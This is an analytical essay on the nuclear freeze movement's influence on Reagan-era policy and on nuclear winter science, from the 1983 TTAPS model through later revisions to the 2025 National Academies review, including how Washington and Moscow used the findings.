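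These documents prove that officials feared the movement, but not that they changed policy because of it. Much of what Maar found concerns the administration's language. James Cicconi, an assistant to the White House chief of staff, recommended adopting "freeze" rhetoric to "win the propaganda battle", which an administration could do without giving up any missiles. Some of Reagan's supporters still thought this language mattered. Terry Dolan, a conservative organiser, complained to Deaver in July 1982 that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration".

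Wittner has better evidence of a changed decision in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. Shultz warned Reagan at the end of 1982 that allied governments could not withstand public pressure against the new missiles unless Washington offered reasonable arms control proposals. By March 1983 he had persuaded Reagan to set the zero option aside and propose equal numbers of missiles on each side. But the pressure came mainly from protesters in Western Europe, and Reagan changed his position seven months before he saw *The Day After*. The change also moved him away from the terms of the eventual INF Treaty, which returned to zero.

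The movement had mixed results in Congress. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit it with stimulating the votes of December 1982 that held up money for the MX missile. They write that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons programme. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but it was not binding, and within a week or so Congress authorised money for the MX. Reagan eventually got 50 of the 200 missiles he had first proposed. Shultz later said that this weakness in land-based missiles was a reason to push hard on the START negotiations, which supports Wittner's claim that the resistance gave officials a reason to bargain.

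Other scholars doubt that the movement had much influence, and Maar names J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson among them. He also criticises Lettow and the Andersons for explaining the president's policy by Reagan's private hatred of nuclear weapons. Maar argues that Reagan left nuclear diplomacy largely to hardliners, who moved only under political pressure. The two explanations are compatible. Reagan's wishes can explain why he favoured deep cuts, and fear of Congress, allies and voters can explain why officials who disliked arms control went along with negotiations.

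The physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that missile defence would be "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a nuclear freeze. If his argument carried any weight with Reagan, the freeze movement helped to bring about SDI, a weapons programme that most of its members detested. Reagan had liked the idea of missile defence since the 1960s, though, so Teller was writing to someone who already agreed with him. Maar thinks SDI took the movement's momentum by offering another way to escape nuclear war.

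### What the film added

By the time ABC showed *The Day After*, the freeze movement was past its peak. Its great rally in New York was in June 1982, with crowd estimates ranging from 500,000 to nearly a million. Even before the movement won state ballot votes that November, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* reported that some people thought the freeze had "fizzled as a movement". In a poll for TIME after those votes, only 32 percent of Americans saw it as a genuine grass-roots campaign, down from 38 percent in June. The Soviet downing of the Korean airliner then made it harder to argue for trusting Moscow with any agreement, and by the time of the broadcast the Senate had set the freeze aside.

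The largest change in public opinion had also come earlier. NORC, a survey organisation, found that support for higher defence spending fell by half between 1980 and 1982, the largest shift on any question in the first 14 years of its General Social Survey. Support kept falling, to 15 percent in 1985. The film aired in the middle of this decline, so it is difficult to credit the film with any part of it.

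The broadcast gave the movement a burst of activity. Overpeck mentions vigils, town meetings and new local groups, and he thinks the film encouraged many people to take part in the debate even though it changed few opinions. Six months later, one high-school student said nuclear policy would be a major factor in their first vote, partly because of the film. Another said he and his friends thought it was a flop and had soon stopped talking about it. Physicians for Social Responsibility, one of the groups that had organised around the broadcast, said the public had become more eager to learn and act, but cited no research.

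The film probably had its best chance of influencing policy indirectly through the 1984 election. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, told Wittner that public fear of nuclear war remained "a huge vulnerability" and that as late as early August his team thought Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, was close enough to win. Reagan softened his language that year and received the Soviet foreign minister at the White House in September. *The Day After* may have helped sustain public fear for a few weeks or months. But that fear had worried Reagan's aides since the spring of 1982, and Wittner reports no remark by Wirthlin connecting it to the film.

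## How nuclear winter was calculated and how well the result has held up

Leaders had reason to trust the nuclear winter claim only as far as they could trust the series of estimates behind it, from the number of warheads used to the size of the next harvest. Some estimates rested on solid physics and others were close to guesswork. Scientists have been revising them for more than forty years and still disagree about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere.

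### From warheads to failed harvests

The argument has seven steps:

1. Warheads explode over cities, or over military and industrial targets near them.
2. The flash of heat and the blast start fires, which may merge and burn whole districts.
3. The fires turn a few percent of what they burn into smoke. Part of the smoke is soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight far better than the rest.
4. Hot air carries the smoke upwards. Rain washes some of it out, but smoke that gets above the rain clouds can stay there for months or years.
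5. The smoke spreads and absorbs sunlight.
6. The ground below cools.
7. Cold, darkness and lack of rain ruin crops, including those of countries that took no part in the war.

According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), scientists understand how smoke absorbs sunlight and cools the surface better than they understand the fires and the smoke they would produce, or the effects on food and society, which depend on how people behave. Climate models also cannot predict which targets people would choose.

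Soot cools the ground because it blocks sunlight but lets most of the ground's infrared heat escape, the reverse of what greenhouse gases do. Levi and Rothman, in *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review in Physics Today, illustrate this with a deliberately crude model in which the ground starts at 30°C. If a thick layer of smoke lies above the greenhouse gases, it absorbs all the sunlight and radiates half the energy back to space, and the ground cools to −39°C. If the same smoke lies below the gases, they trap its heat and the ground cools only to 9°C. The model leaves out moving air, so these temperatures aren't forecasts, but they show why the height of the smoke matters as well as the amount.

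### Crutzen and Birks, and the first temperatures

Before 1982, researchers who studied nuclear war and the atmosphere worried mainly about dust and damage to the ozone layer. Dust alone didn't look catastrophic. After the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, the Northern Hemisphere's average temperature may have dropped by less than 1°C the next year, though New England had snow in June. Levi and Rothman expect a similar drop from the dust of a large war.

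The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks were the first to quantify the smoke from a nuclear war. In a 1982 paper in the journal Ambio, they assumed that such a war would burn a million square kilometres of forest. They estimated, in a passage quoted on the website AZ Quotes, that the smoke would cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half and possibly by more than 99 percent. They suspected that burning cities and oil stores would produce even more smoke. They did not calculate whether the ground would warm or cool.

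Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan had studied volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and dust storms on Mars, and they adapted their models to nuclear war. They published their results in December 1983 as the TTAPS paper.

The TTAPS model was one-dimensional. A single column of air represented the whole Northern Hemisphere, and the temperature at each height was calculated from sunlight, infrared radiation and rising warm air. In the model, smoke covered the hemisphere instantly and evenly. There were no winds to carry smoke and no oceans to release stored heat. But the model ran fast enough for the group to simulate many different wars, and the larger climate models of the time were too slow for that.

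In the baseline war, the two sides explode 5,000 megatons, where one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. They aim 1,000 megatons at urban and industrial targets and the rest at military ones. The fires burn about 240,000 square kilometres of city and 500,000 of forest, and add roughly 225 million tonnes of smoke to the atmosphere. More than half of the smoke comes from the outer parts of cities. Levi and Rothman set out the calculation for the fires in those outer areas, with the range they thought plausible for each number.

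| Outer-city fires | TTAPS baseline | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 228,000 km² | 57,000–228,000 km² |
| Fuel burned per square metre | 15 kg | 10–40 kg |
| Share of fuel that becomes fine smoke | 4.5% | 1–4% |
| Share of smoke left after early rain | 75% | 50–100% |
| Smoke added to the atmosphere | 115 million tonnes | 3–228 million tonnes |

In the baseline, the fires consume 3.4 billion tonnes of material and produce about 154 million tonnes of smoke, of which 115 million remain in the air after rain removes the rest. None of the ranges in the table is wider than a factor of four, but they are multiplied together, and Levi and Rothman got a range of 4 to 318 million tonnes for all the fires combined.

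With the baseline smoke, the temperature over land fell by about 30°C within 20 days and was still below normal a year later. The abstract of *Nuclear winter* gives average light levels of a few percent of normal and land temperatures of −15 to −25°C for many simulated wars of several thousand megatons. In a separate run with dust but no smoke, the temperature fell by at most 7°C but stayed low for many months, so the smoke caused the severe cold and the dust prolonged it.

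These temperatures are for a planet without oceans. The TTAPS group estimated that oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30 percent in the middle of continents and 70 percent near coasts, so a drop of 30°C would become 21°C inland and 9°C near coasts.

The most striking result was that the "100-megaton city attack", with 2 percent of the baseline's explosive power, cooled the land about as sharply as the baseline war did. People often cited this scenario as proof that even a small exchange could ruin the climate. Hopkins had passed over this part of Sagan's message in his advice to the White House.

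Levi and Rothman explain that the scenario is a special case because every bomb has to explode over a built-up city centre. By their estimate, the attack would burn about a tenth of the area of some 1,000 cities with more than 500 million inhabitants in total, so it would not be a small war. The TTAPS group also doubled the fuel per square metre and the share of each city that counted as its centre, and more than doubled the share of fuel that became lasting smoke. Together these changes raised the amount of smoke nearly tenfold, from roughly 14 million tonnes under the baseline assumptions to about 135 million. When scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put about 15 million tonnes into an early three-dimensional model, only a few places cooled, and only by a few degrees.

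Early in 1984, a careful adviser could have told a president that smoke from a large nuclear war might freeze farmland far from the fighting, and that the government should study this urgently. The mechanism was sound, and support for it was growing. In *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984) used a three-dimensional model and found that temperatures in continental interiors could fall well below freezing within days in any season. But they set the amount and position of the smoke in advance. The adviser should have added that nobody had measured the smoke from a burning modern city, that the most quoted temperatures left out the oceans, and that the 100-megaton result depended too heavily on its assumptions to guide policy.

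### How much sunlight the smoke would stop

Anyone with a calculator can check how much direct sunlight a given amount of smoke blocks. The fraction that gets through is exp(−τ), where τ is the optical depth. τ equals the grams of smoke above each square metre of ground multiplied by the area that each gram blocks.

If 150 million tonnes of soot spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, which has an area of about 255 million square kilometres, there would be about 0.6 grams above each square metre. If each gram absorbed as much light as an opaque sheet of 5 square metres, the optical depth would be about 2.9, and about 5 percent of direct sunlight would reach the ground (exp(−2.9) ≈ 0.05). If 5 million tonnes spread over the whole globe instead, there would be about 0.01 grams above each square metre, the optical depth would be about 0.05, and about 95 percent of direct sunlight would reach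 the ground.

The result depends heavily on how much light each gram of smoke absorbs, and published values differ. *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1985 report on nuclear war, uses 2 square metres per gram. Levi and Rothman give 2 to 5 for smoke. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986), in *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust*, report that laboratory measurements of nearly pure soot consistently fall between 8 and 10.

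| Smoke and area | Absorption (m² per gram) | Optical depth | Direct beam reaching the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million tonnes, Northern Hemisphere | 2 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 150 million tonnes, Northern Hemisphere | 5 | 2.9 | 5% |
| 150 million tonnes, Northern Hemisphere | 10 | 5.9 | 0.3% |
| 5 million tonnes, whole globe | 5 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 5 million tonnes, whole globe | 10 | 0.1 | 91% |

The published values differ mostly because they describe different materials. Pittock and colleagues recommend multiplying 10 square metres per gram by the fraction of the smoke that is black carbon. The National Research Council assumed that city smoke was about one-fifth carbon, which gives its value of 2. A value of 5 would suit smoke that was half carbon, and burning oil and plastics can produce such smoke.

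This also makes it easy to compare old and new studies incorrectly. In the mid-1980s, "150 million tonnes" meant smoke that contained about 30 million tonnes of black carbon. In recent studies it usually means 150 million tonnes of black carbon alone, five times as much of the material that causes the cooling.

The formula covers only the direct beam. Some scattered light also reaches the ground, which makes the day a little brighter than the table shows. But the sun is seldom overhead, and slanting light passes through more smoke. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, the light's path through the smoke is twice as long, so an optical depth of 2.9 lets through 0.3 percent of the beam instead of 5 percent.

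Because the formula is exponential, the first few tens of millions of tonnes of smoke cause most of the darkening. The National Research Council calculated that its baseline of 180 million tonnes, spread over the northern mid-latitudes, was far more than needed to block nearly all sunlight. It would have to fall by a factor of about four, to 40 or 50 million tonnes, before the ground became much brighter. Below that level, the effects would shrink quickly. This is why the TTAPS results for large wars hardly changed when the group varied the amount of smoke, while the results for small wars were so sensitive to it.

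Gaps in the smoke also let more sunlight through. If the 150 million tonnes in the example covered only half the hemisphere, twice as thickly, that half would be almost black, but the other half would have full sunlight. On average, 50 percent of the beam would get through instead of 5 percent. A model that spreads the smoke evenly therefore gives close to the darkest possible result.

### The revisions of 1985 and 1986

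The National Research Council used a 6,500-megaton war as its baseline and put the smoke at 20 to 650 million tonnes, a range around its central estimate. Its committee said the problem was too complex for detailed quantitative prediction. The committee ran the TTAPS model on its own figures but warned against treating the resulting temperatures as typical, because the model left out the warming effect of the sea, the gaps between smoke clouds and changes in ordinary clouds.

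The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international body, published a larger assessment soon afterwards. SCOPE's *Physical and Atmospheric Effects* estimates that a major war would leave 50 to 150 million tonnes of smoke in the atmosphere, containing about 30 million tonnes of black carbon. That much carbon over the northern mid-latitudes would cut sunlight at the ground by at least 90 percent. In the warmer half of the year, land under dense patches of smoke could cool by 20 to 40°C within days. Average summer temperatures in the mid-latitudes could fall to autumn or early winter levels for weeks, and the monsoon rains of Asia and Africa could fail. After a winter war, many places might have little more than a severe winter.

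The figure of 30 million tonnes of carbon is less secure than it looks. The National Research Council and a group led by Crutzen both arrived at it, but Pittock and colleagues show that they used different assumptions. The Council assumed that 7.5 billion tonnes of material would burn and produce a lot of smoke with little carbon in it. Crutzen's group assumed that only 2.7 billion tonnes would burn, including a good deal of oil, asphalt and plastic, and would produce less smoke with a much higher carbon content. Since their fuel estimates differ by almost a factor of three, their agreement on the carbon figure is partly luck.

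Estimates of how much forest would burn fell sharply. The TTAPS group had assumed half a million square kilometres. Levi and Rothman cite R. D. Small and B. W. Bush, who calculated that an attack on targets outside cities would burn at most 70,000 square kilometres of forest, even in the driest season. But cities mattered more to the result, because their smoke contains more carbon.

The effect of rain was the hardest part to estimate. Studies at the time assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50 percent of the smoke within a day, which SCOPE calls "a major uncertainty in all current assessments". The evidence from real fires was mixed. SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* cites an estimate that 5 to 10 centimetres of rain fell on parts of Hiroshima within three hours of the bombing. But when researchers in France burned oil in a huge outdoor burner, the smoke caused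 rain in only one of dozens of tests. In 1950, smoke from forest fires in western Canada drifted as far as Europe and lowered daytime temperatures in Washington by several degrees, which shows that smoke can stay in the air over long distances.

*Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) then reported much milder results. In its three-dimensional model, winds carried the smoke, rain removed it, and oceans warmed the air over the land. Summer cooling in the mid-latitudes looked more like the arrival of autumn than of winter, and the phrase "nuclear autumn" caught on. Thompson and Schneider considered a global apocalypse extremely unlikely, but they still expected serious damage to harvests. Both had helped write the 1984 paper that had simulated freezing continents, and the milder result was easier to trust because they were correcting their own work.

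Another discovery worked in the opposite direction, because soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot with it. In a model by Robert Malone and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, 170 million tonnes of smoke started between 2 and 5 kilometres up in July, and some of it rose to between 15 and 25 kilometres, well above the rain. After 20 days, ten times as much smoke remained as when the model ignored this heating. If this is right, the first weeks could be milder than TTAPS had calculated, but a weaker cooling could last much longer.

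By the end of 1986, a careful adviser should have stopped quoting the TTAPS temperatures as the likely outcome. There was no longer good support for the claim that a 100-megaton war would cause a nuclear winter, or for talk of human extinction. The adviser could still have said that a major war in spring or summer might destroy a year's crops across the Northern Hemisphere, because a drop of a few degrees at the wrong time can be enough to do so. Many countries that depended on imported food would have suffered even if no bombs fell on them.

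Some scientists were harsher. George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter the worst "misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember, according to a blog post, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016). The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for a lack of scientific integrity. Their strongest evidence was the way Sagan had presented the work. He had raised the possibility of human extinction and was already arguing for cutting arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size while the TTAPS paper was still in press (Sagan, 1983). That is a fair complaint about publicity, but it doesn't make the physics wrong. The TTAPS team later accepted part of the criticism. *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (Browne, 1990) reported that they had revised their estimates and expected a smaller drop in temperature.

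### Modelling since 2007 and the argument over soot

Climate modellers returned to the subject years after the Cold War, with models that covered the ocean and the upper atmosphere in much more detail. Robock (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 roughly Hiroshima-sized bombs and send 5 million tonnes of soot upwards. His co-authors included Turco and Toon, who had also co-written the TTAPS paper. In the simulation, the soot rose into the stratosphere and the world cooled by an average of about 1.25°C for several years.

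In the worked example, 5 million tonnes of soot blocked only 5 to 9 percent of direct sunlight. But soot above the rain clouds keeps blocking that light for years, and the cooling in Robock's simulation was greater than the cooling after the Tambora eruption. The early models had missed this. A small amount of smoke that rises high enough may do a lot of damage over several years, even if it does little in its first month.

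For a war between the United States and Russia, recent studies usually assume 150 million tonnes of soot. Coupe (2019) compared two climate models for this case, and in both, much of the Northern Hemisphere stayed below freezing in summer. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues combined such simulations with models of crops and fisheries, and estimated in Nature Food that more than five billion people could starve. With these figures, researchers are again predicting a severe nuclear winter, as they did in 1983. But both climate models started with the same soot already high in the atmosphere, so their agreement is evidence about how the climate would respond, not about whether burning cities would put the soot there.

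In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, modeled the same war between India and Pakistan but simulated a burning urban area in detail instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise. In their simulation most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it within weeks, and the effect on the climate was slight. Robock and others replied that the simulated area, which resembled an American suburb, contained too little fuel, and that the team had stopped the simulation before the fire had burned out. The Los Alamos team then simulated a case with far more fuel and stood by its conclusion. In 2020 a group at Livermore found that smoke from fires in lightly built areas stayed near the ground, but that dense fuel could send smoke high enough to cool the planet for years.

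The main question in dispute is therefore whether modern cities would burn as firestorms, in which many fires merge and drive a single powerful column of hot air. Historical evidence is limited. Levi and Rothman report that firestorms followed only about 5 percent of the fire-bombing raids of the Second World War. The Hamburg firestorm sent smoke to an estimated height of 13 kilometres, but it had 470 kilograms of fuel per square metre, while the TTAPS group assumed 100 kilograms in city centres and far less elsewhere. On the other hand, it covered 12 square kilometres, and one modern warhead could ignite several hundred.

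Los Alamos has an obvious interest in the answer, but its researchers were right to calculate how high the smoke would rise, which most earlier studies had assumed. Their result still depends on how a bombed city burns, and nobody has good data on that.

### The 2025 review and the United Nations panel

The US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025. The committee had access to classified information about the smoke nuclear explosions might produce, but it did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much any particular war would cool the planet. It proposed four scenarios for future researchers to study, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. Some had also assumed that each country would fire its whole arsenal,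 when about half is more realistic.

The National Academies reviewers did not settle the dispute over soot. They found that fire models are often inadequate for intense city fires and that most models of rising smoke can't properly represent moisture, clouds and rain. Old city fires are a poor guide because building materials have changed. A blast can put out flames as well as start them, and scientists don't know how well rubble burns. The reviewers advised researchers to stop relying on simple assumptions about the height of the smoke. This advice supports the Los Alamos approach, but the gaps in fire models weaken the Los Alamos result too. The reviewers mainly recommended that several teams run different models of the same war scenarios and compare the results. Researchers have relied on a single model for the oceans, which could stay cold for decades after the smoke had gone.

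Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear* reports that speakers at the study's launch urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". Planners need to know how likely the milder results are, but an extreme case with even a modest probability may still account for most of the expected deaths.

A second review is under way. The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, and the panel's report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The UN last did a broad study of this kind in 1988. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, reports that 144 countries backed the resolution and that Britain, France and Russia voted against it. One of the panel's 21 members, Manvendra Dubey, works at Los Alamos, according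 to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes an April 2026 consultation in New York with governments and scientific experts on the panel's work.

Today an adviser could tell a leader with fair confidence that 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere would bring freezing summers and worldwide famine, but nobody knows whether a war fought with current arsenals would put that much there. For a war between India and Pakistan, published results range from almost no effect on the climate to several years of poor harvests around the world. The milder results depend on fire models that the National Academies reviewers consider inadequate for burning cities, and no one can responsibly say how many warheads would be safe to use.

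## How Washington and Moscow used nuclear winter

Sagan wanted the nuclear winter findings to change policy, and he began campaigning before they were published. The TTAPS group presented them in Washington on 31 October and 1 November 1983 at "The World After Nuclear War", a conference with a television link to scientists in Moscow. Sagan admitted that nobody could test the theory by experiment, "or at least, not more than once" (quoted in The World, 2016). He also wrote about it for Parade, a Sunday newspaper magazine, and for Foreign Affairs, a journal for diplomats and officials.

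Other scientists examined the work at a meeting in Massachusetts in April, and an American weapons laboratory had reached similar conclusions by August, months before *Science* published the paper on 23 December. In Moscow, leading members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences endorsed the theory. Yet neither government changed its plans, which suggests that credibility was not enough to move policy.

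### Sagan's limit on warheads

Sagan's Foreign Affairs article *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) argued that the world's arsenals should fall below the level that could trigger a nuclear winter. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret interagency assessment, puts his threshold at 500 to 2,000 warheads, depending on their power and targets. A critical article in Reason magazine (1985) gives his goal as fewer than 1,000 weapons worldwide. The superpowers then had about 59,000, so meeting that goal would have meant giving up more than 98 percent of them.

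He reasoned that a country that used more warheads than the threshold would ruin its own harvests even if nobody fired back. Because leaders could not be sure of stopping below the threshold once a war had started, he concluded that the only safe course was to own too few weapons to reach it.

The idea of a threshold is problematic because the climate responds to smoke, and the amount of smoke depends on what burns. A limit on warheads therefore means little without some limit on targets. In the TTAPS results, a 3,000-megaton attack that avoided cities affected the climate less than a 100-megaton attack on city centres, though the group had assumed smokier fires for the city attack. The damage would also worsen gradually, as the CIA assessment points out, with no single warhead tipping the world into winter.

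Countries with small arsenals may also be the most likely to burn cities. A government with thousands of accurate missiles can aim at enemy missile silos, but one with a few hundred can hardly hope to destroy them all, so it deters by threatening cities. The TTAPS scenario for an attack on cities involved 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each. Two countries that had cut their forces to about Sagan's limit could still have fought a war on that scale.

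Advocates of deterrence also objected that a small force is easier to destroy in a surprise attack. Sagan could answer that such an attack would be suicidal because of its effect on the climate. But in that case nuclear winter strengthens deterrence, and a defence secretary could ask why he should give up any weapons.

Part of Sagan's case still holds. Every other remedy, such as sparing cities or stopping after a few strikes, requires leaders to make careful decisions during a nuclear war, with working communications and an enemy who cooperates. Cuts can be made before any war, and a dismantled warhead can't go off by mistake. The science therefore gave a reason for deep cuts, but it did not support any particular number. Sagan also argued more simply in Parade that the arsenals were far larger than deterrence could need, because the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or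 more. That is a good argument, and it does not depend on smoke affecting the weather.

### Washington's own evidence

American officials had evidence besides Sagan's. In August 1983 scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, finished an internal study of a war with about 6,300 warheads. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a reprint of a National Security Archive text, reports their finding that smoke could cut the light reaching the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the land by up to 30°C in places. The scientists stressed how uncertain this was and admitted that one of their main assumptions, that smoke would leave the air at the normal rate, was clearly wrong. They still judged their results to be in "qualitative accord" with those of the TTAPS group.

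Edward Teller, Livermore's founder and a leading promoter of SDI, had never thought of nuclear winter and looked for ways to refute it. He criticised the theory in Nature, with help from the laboratory's staff, but conceded that the "possibility of nuclear winter has not been excluded". By February 1984 the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for studying the effects of nuclear weapons, was giving a briefing that referred to "atmospheric trauma", according to the National Security Archive (2022).

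So the finding had reached the Pentagon through its own experts, the kind of source officials normally trust. In March 1985 the defence secretary sent Congress a report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). Its discussion of policy covers deterrence, the modernisation of strategic weapons, arms reductions, SDI and civil defence, a list that closely matched what the administration was already doing.

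Sagan told a joint hearing of two House subcommittees that the Pentagon had used the study to justify its policies instead of reconsidering them. As a student paper, he said, it would earn "a 'D,' or maybe a 'C minus'" if he was in a good mood. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study* similarly reports that the Pentagon accepted that a nuclear war might cause a deep freeze that ended civilisation, but saw no need to re-examine its strategy.

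In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the historian Lawrence Badash describes the department's main claim, that the military build-up would prevent nuclear war and therefore nuclear winter. The logic is plausible, because nuclear winter made a failure of deterrence more harmful but did not show which policy was least likely to fail. Someone who already believed that new missiles kept the peace had, if anything, a stronger reason to want them.

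There was also a technical case for more accurate weapons. A more accurate missile can destroy its target with a smaller explosion, which should start fewer fires. This helps only if the target is away from a city. Accurate missiles also threaten the other side's silos, so modernisation could have reduced the smoke from each warhead while making war more likely.

### Reagan and the year without a summer

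Reagan made his best-known comment on nuclear winter on 11 February 1985, in an interview with four New York Times reporters. *Transcript of Reagan Interview on a Range of Foreign Issues* (Weinraub, Smith and colleagues, 1985) contains part of the interview, and the Reagan Library (1985) has the official transcript.

Reagan brought up nuclear winter himself when the reporters asked whether SDI was supposed to protect whole cities or only missile sites. He replied that, according to many reputable scientists, a nuclear war might have no winner because it would "wipe out the Earth as we know it". He recalled that volcanoes in the 1800s had brought snow in July to temperate countries, in what people called the year without a summer. If one volcano could do that, he asked, what would a whole nuclear exchange do? He said the nuclear winter that scientists were talking about was "possible". He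 concluded that he wanted a defence that kept missiles from reaching their targets, wherever those were.

The transcript is good evidence for the first premise of the influence argument and fair evidence for the second. Reagan had heard of nuclear winter and thought it might happen. The volcano comparison was sensible, since the TTAPS group had studied eruptions too. But he used the finding to defend a programme he had announced seven months before the Washington conference. Earlier in the interview, reporters asked whether he would give up SDI if Moscow accepted deep cuts in offensive weapons, and he said no. Sagan and Reagan both wanted to get rid of most or all nuclear weapons, and each thought the new science supported the approach he had already chosen.

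Nuclear winter science gave rather weak support to Reagan's case for missile defence. The baseline TTAPS war involved 10,400 warheads. To bring that below 1,000, defences on both sides would have had to stop more than 90 percent of them and protect cities as well as missile sites. The Soviet commentator Lev Semeyko wrote in the newspaper Izvestia in January 1986 that any shield would leak and that Americans behind it would still freeze. He was writing propaganda, but he was right about the arithmetic. A study for the Defense Nuclear Agency found that missile defence could either lower or raise the risk of nuclear winter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The study did not represent official policy.

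### Research money and war plans

The finding's clearest effect in Washington was more research. The GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 1986 that the government had spent about $3.5 million on nuclear winter studies in the 1985 fiscal year and planned to spend $5.5 million in 1986. (The report is in the National Security Archive's collection.) Both amounts were less than the $7 million ABC had spent on *The Day After*.

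The same Defense Nuclear Agency study raised questions about which targets to choose and whether civil defence could cope with the long aftermath. There is little sign that anyone acted on them. A spokesman for the agency responsible for civil defence told the Los Angeles Times that the agency "has not gone into the long-range implications". Officials were still studying the aftermath in 1988, five years after the announcement, when an interagency study projected that a nuclear war would severely disrupt food supplies.

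The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its research for the American military, concluded in 2023 that nuclear winter has had "very little—if any—impact" on American nuclear strategy. War plans are secret, so an outsider could miss a change in targeting. But in its assessment of December 1984, which was also secret, the CIA wrote that Soviet leaders could see no apparent response to nuclear winter in American strategic programmes, and it gave no hint that they were missing something.

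### A Soviet model built from American parts

The leading Soviet researcher on nuclear winter was Vladimir Aleksandrov, a mathematician at the Academy of Sciences' Computing Center in Moscow. According to the CIA, his superiors moved him into climate research in 1976 and sent him to the United States in 1978 to study general circulation models, which simulate the atmosphere in three dimensions. He returned to the United States in 1980 and 1982 and worked on a Cray supercomputer at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. The Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016) describes him as a gregarious man who loved hamburgers and got an Oregon driving licence.

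In 1983 Aleksandrov and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov began studying nuclear winter, probably on instructions from Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Academy. They had finished a report in English by August, about four months after the TTAPS group had shown its work to other scientists. The CIA thought this was remarkably fast for Soviet science and attributed the speed to the American models that Aleksandrov had brought home.

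Goure's *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (1986) traces the atmospheric part of the Soviet climate model to an American model from 1971. The Soviet model divided the lower atmosphere into two layers and the globe into boxes of 12 degrees latitude by 15 degrees longitude, so each box was more than 1,300 kilometres from north to south. Simulating one year took 40 hours on a Soviet BESM-6 computer but would have taken about eight minutes on a Cray.

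Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's model was crude, but it produced the first three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear winter. It also included a sea whose temperature could change, which the TTAPS model lacked. This was a reasonable way to test whether the cooling would still occur in a more realistic atmosphere.

They also made a serious mistake. Smoke absorbs sunlight, while dust mostly scatters it. They treated the TTAPS figure for all the light that smoke and dust would remove from the direct beam as if all of it were absorbed. The climate scientist Michael MacCracken of Livermore calculated that this was equivalent to assuming about 1,000 million tonnes of smoke instead of 225 million. They had also chosen the most extreme TTAPS war, of 10,000 megatons. Their model cooled parts of the United States by about 40°C.

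In 1985 Stenchikov and an East German colleague, P. Carl, corrected the optical depth from 7 to 2.2. Under the formula exp(−τ), where τ is the optical depth, this raises the share of light that escapes absorption from 0.1 percent to 11 percent. Goure found that other Soviet publications ignored the correction and kept using the 1983 results.

The Soviet research was less independent than Sagan had suggested when he thanked his Soviet colleagues in Foreign Affairs for organising "independent confirmation" of the danger. The Soviet model provided a partly independent check on how the atmosphere would respond to a given amount of smoke, but it took the amount itself, the weakest part of the theory, from Crutzen and Birks and from the TTAPS group. A second Soviet team, Georgy Golitsyn and Alexander Ginzburg, drew on their own studies of dust storms on Mars but also used Western figures for the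 smoke.

### What the intelligence assessments could and couldn't show

In its December 1984 assessment, the CIA judged that the Soviet research came almost entirely from American "ideas, data, and models". It described a well-organised Soviet campaign aimed mainly at foreign scientists, who were meant to persuade the Western public, and eventually its leaders, that the American arsenal was too large. Soviet scientists admitted errors and uncertainties in private, but repeated in public that the effects were certain and severe. Aleksandrov told a Soviet press agency that even a 100-megaton war would end the human race or reduce it to a level "lower than prehistoric".

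Goure reached the same view from published Soviet sources in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985). In November 1983, Sagan had asked the Soviets for data from their old atmospheric nuclear tests and large forest fires, and asked which kinds of war their planners thought likely, but they sent nothing useful. Goure also found no published Soviet criticism of the theory, which is suspicious for a subject with so many unknowns.

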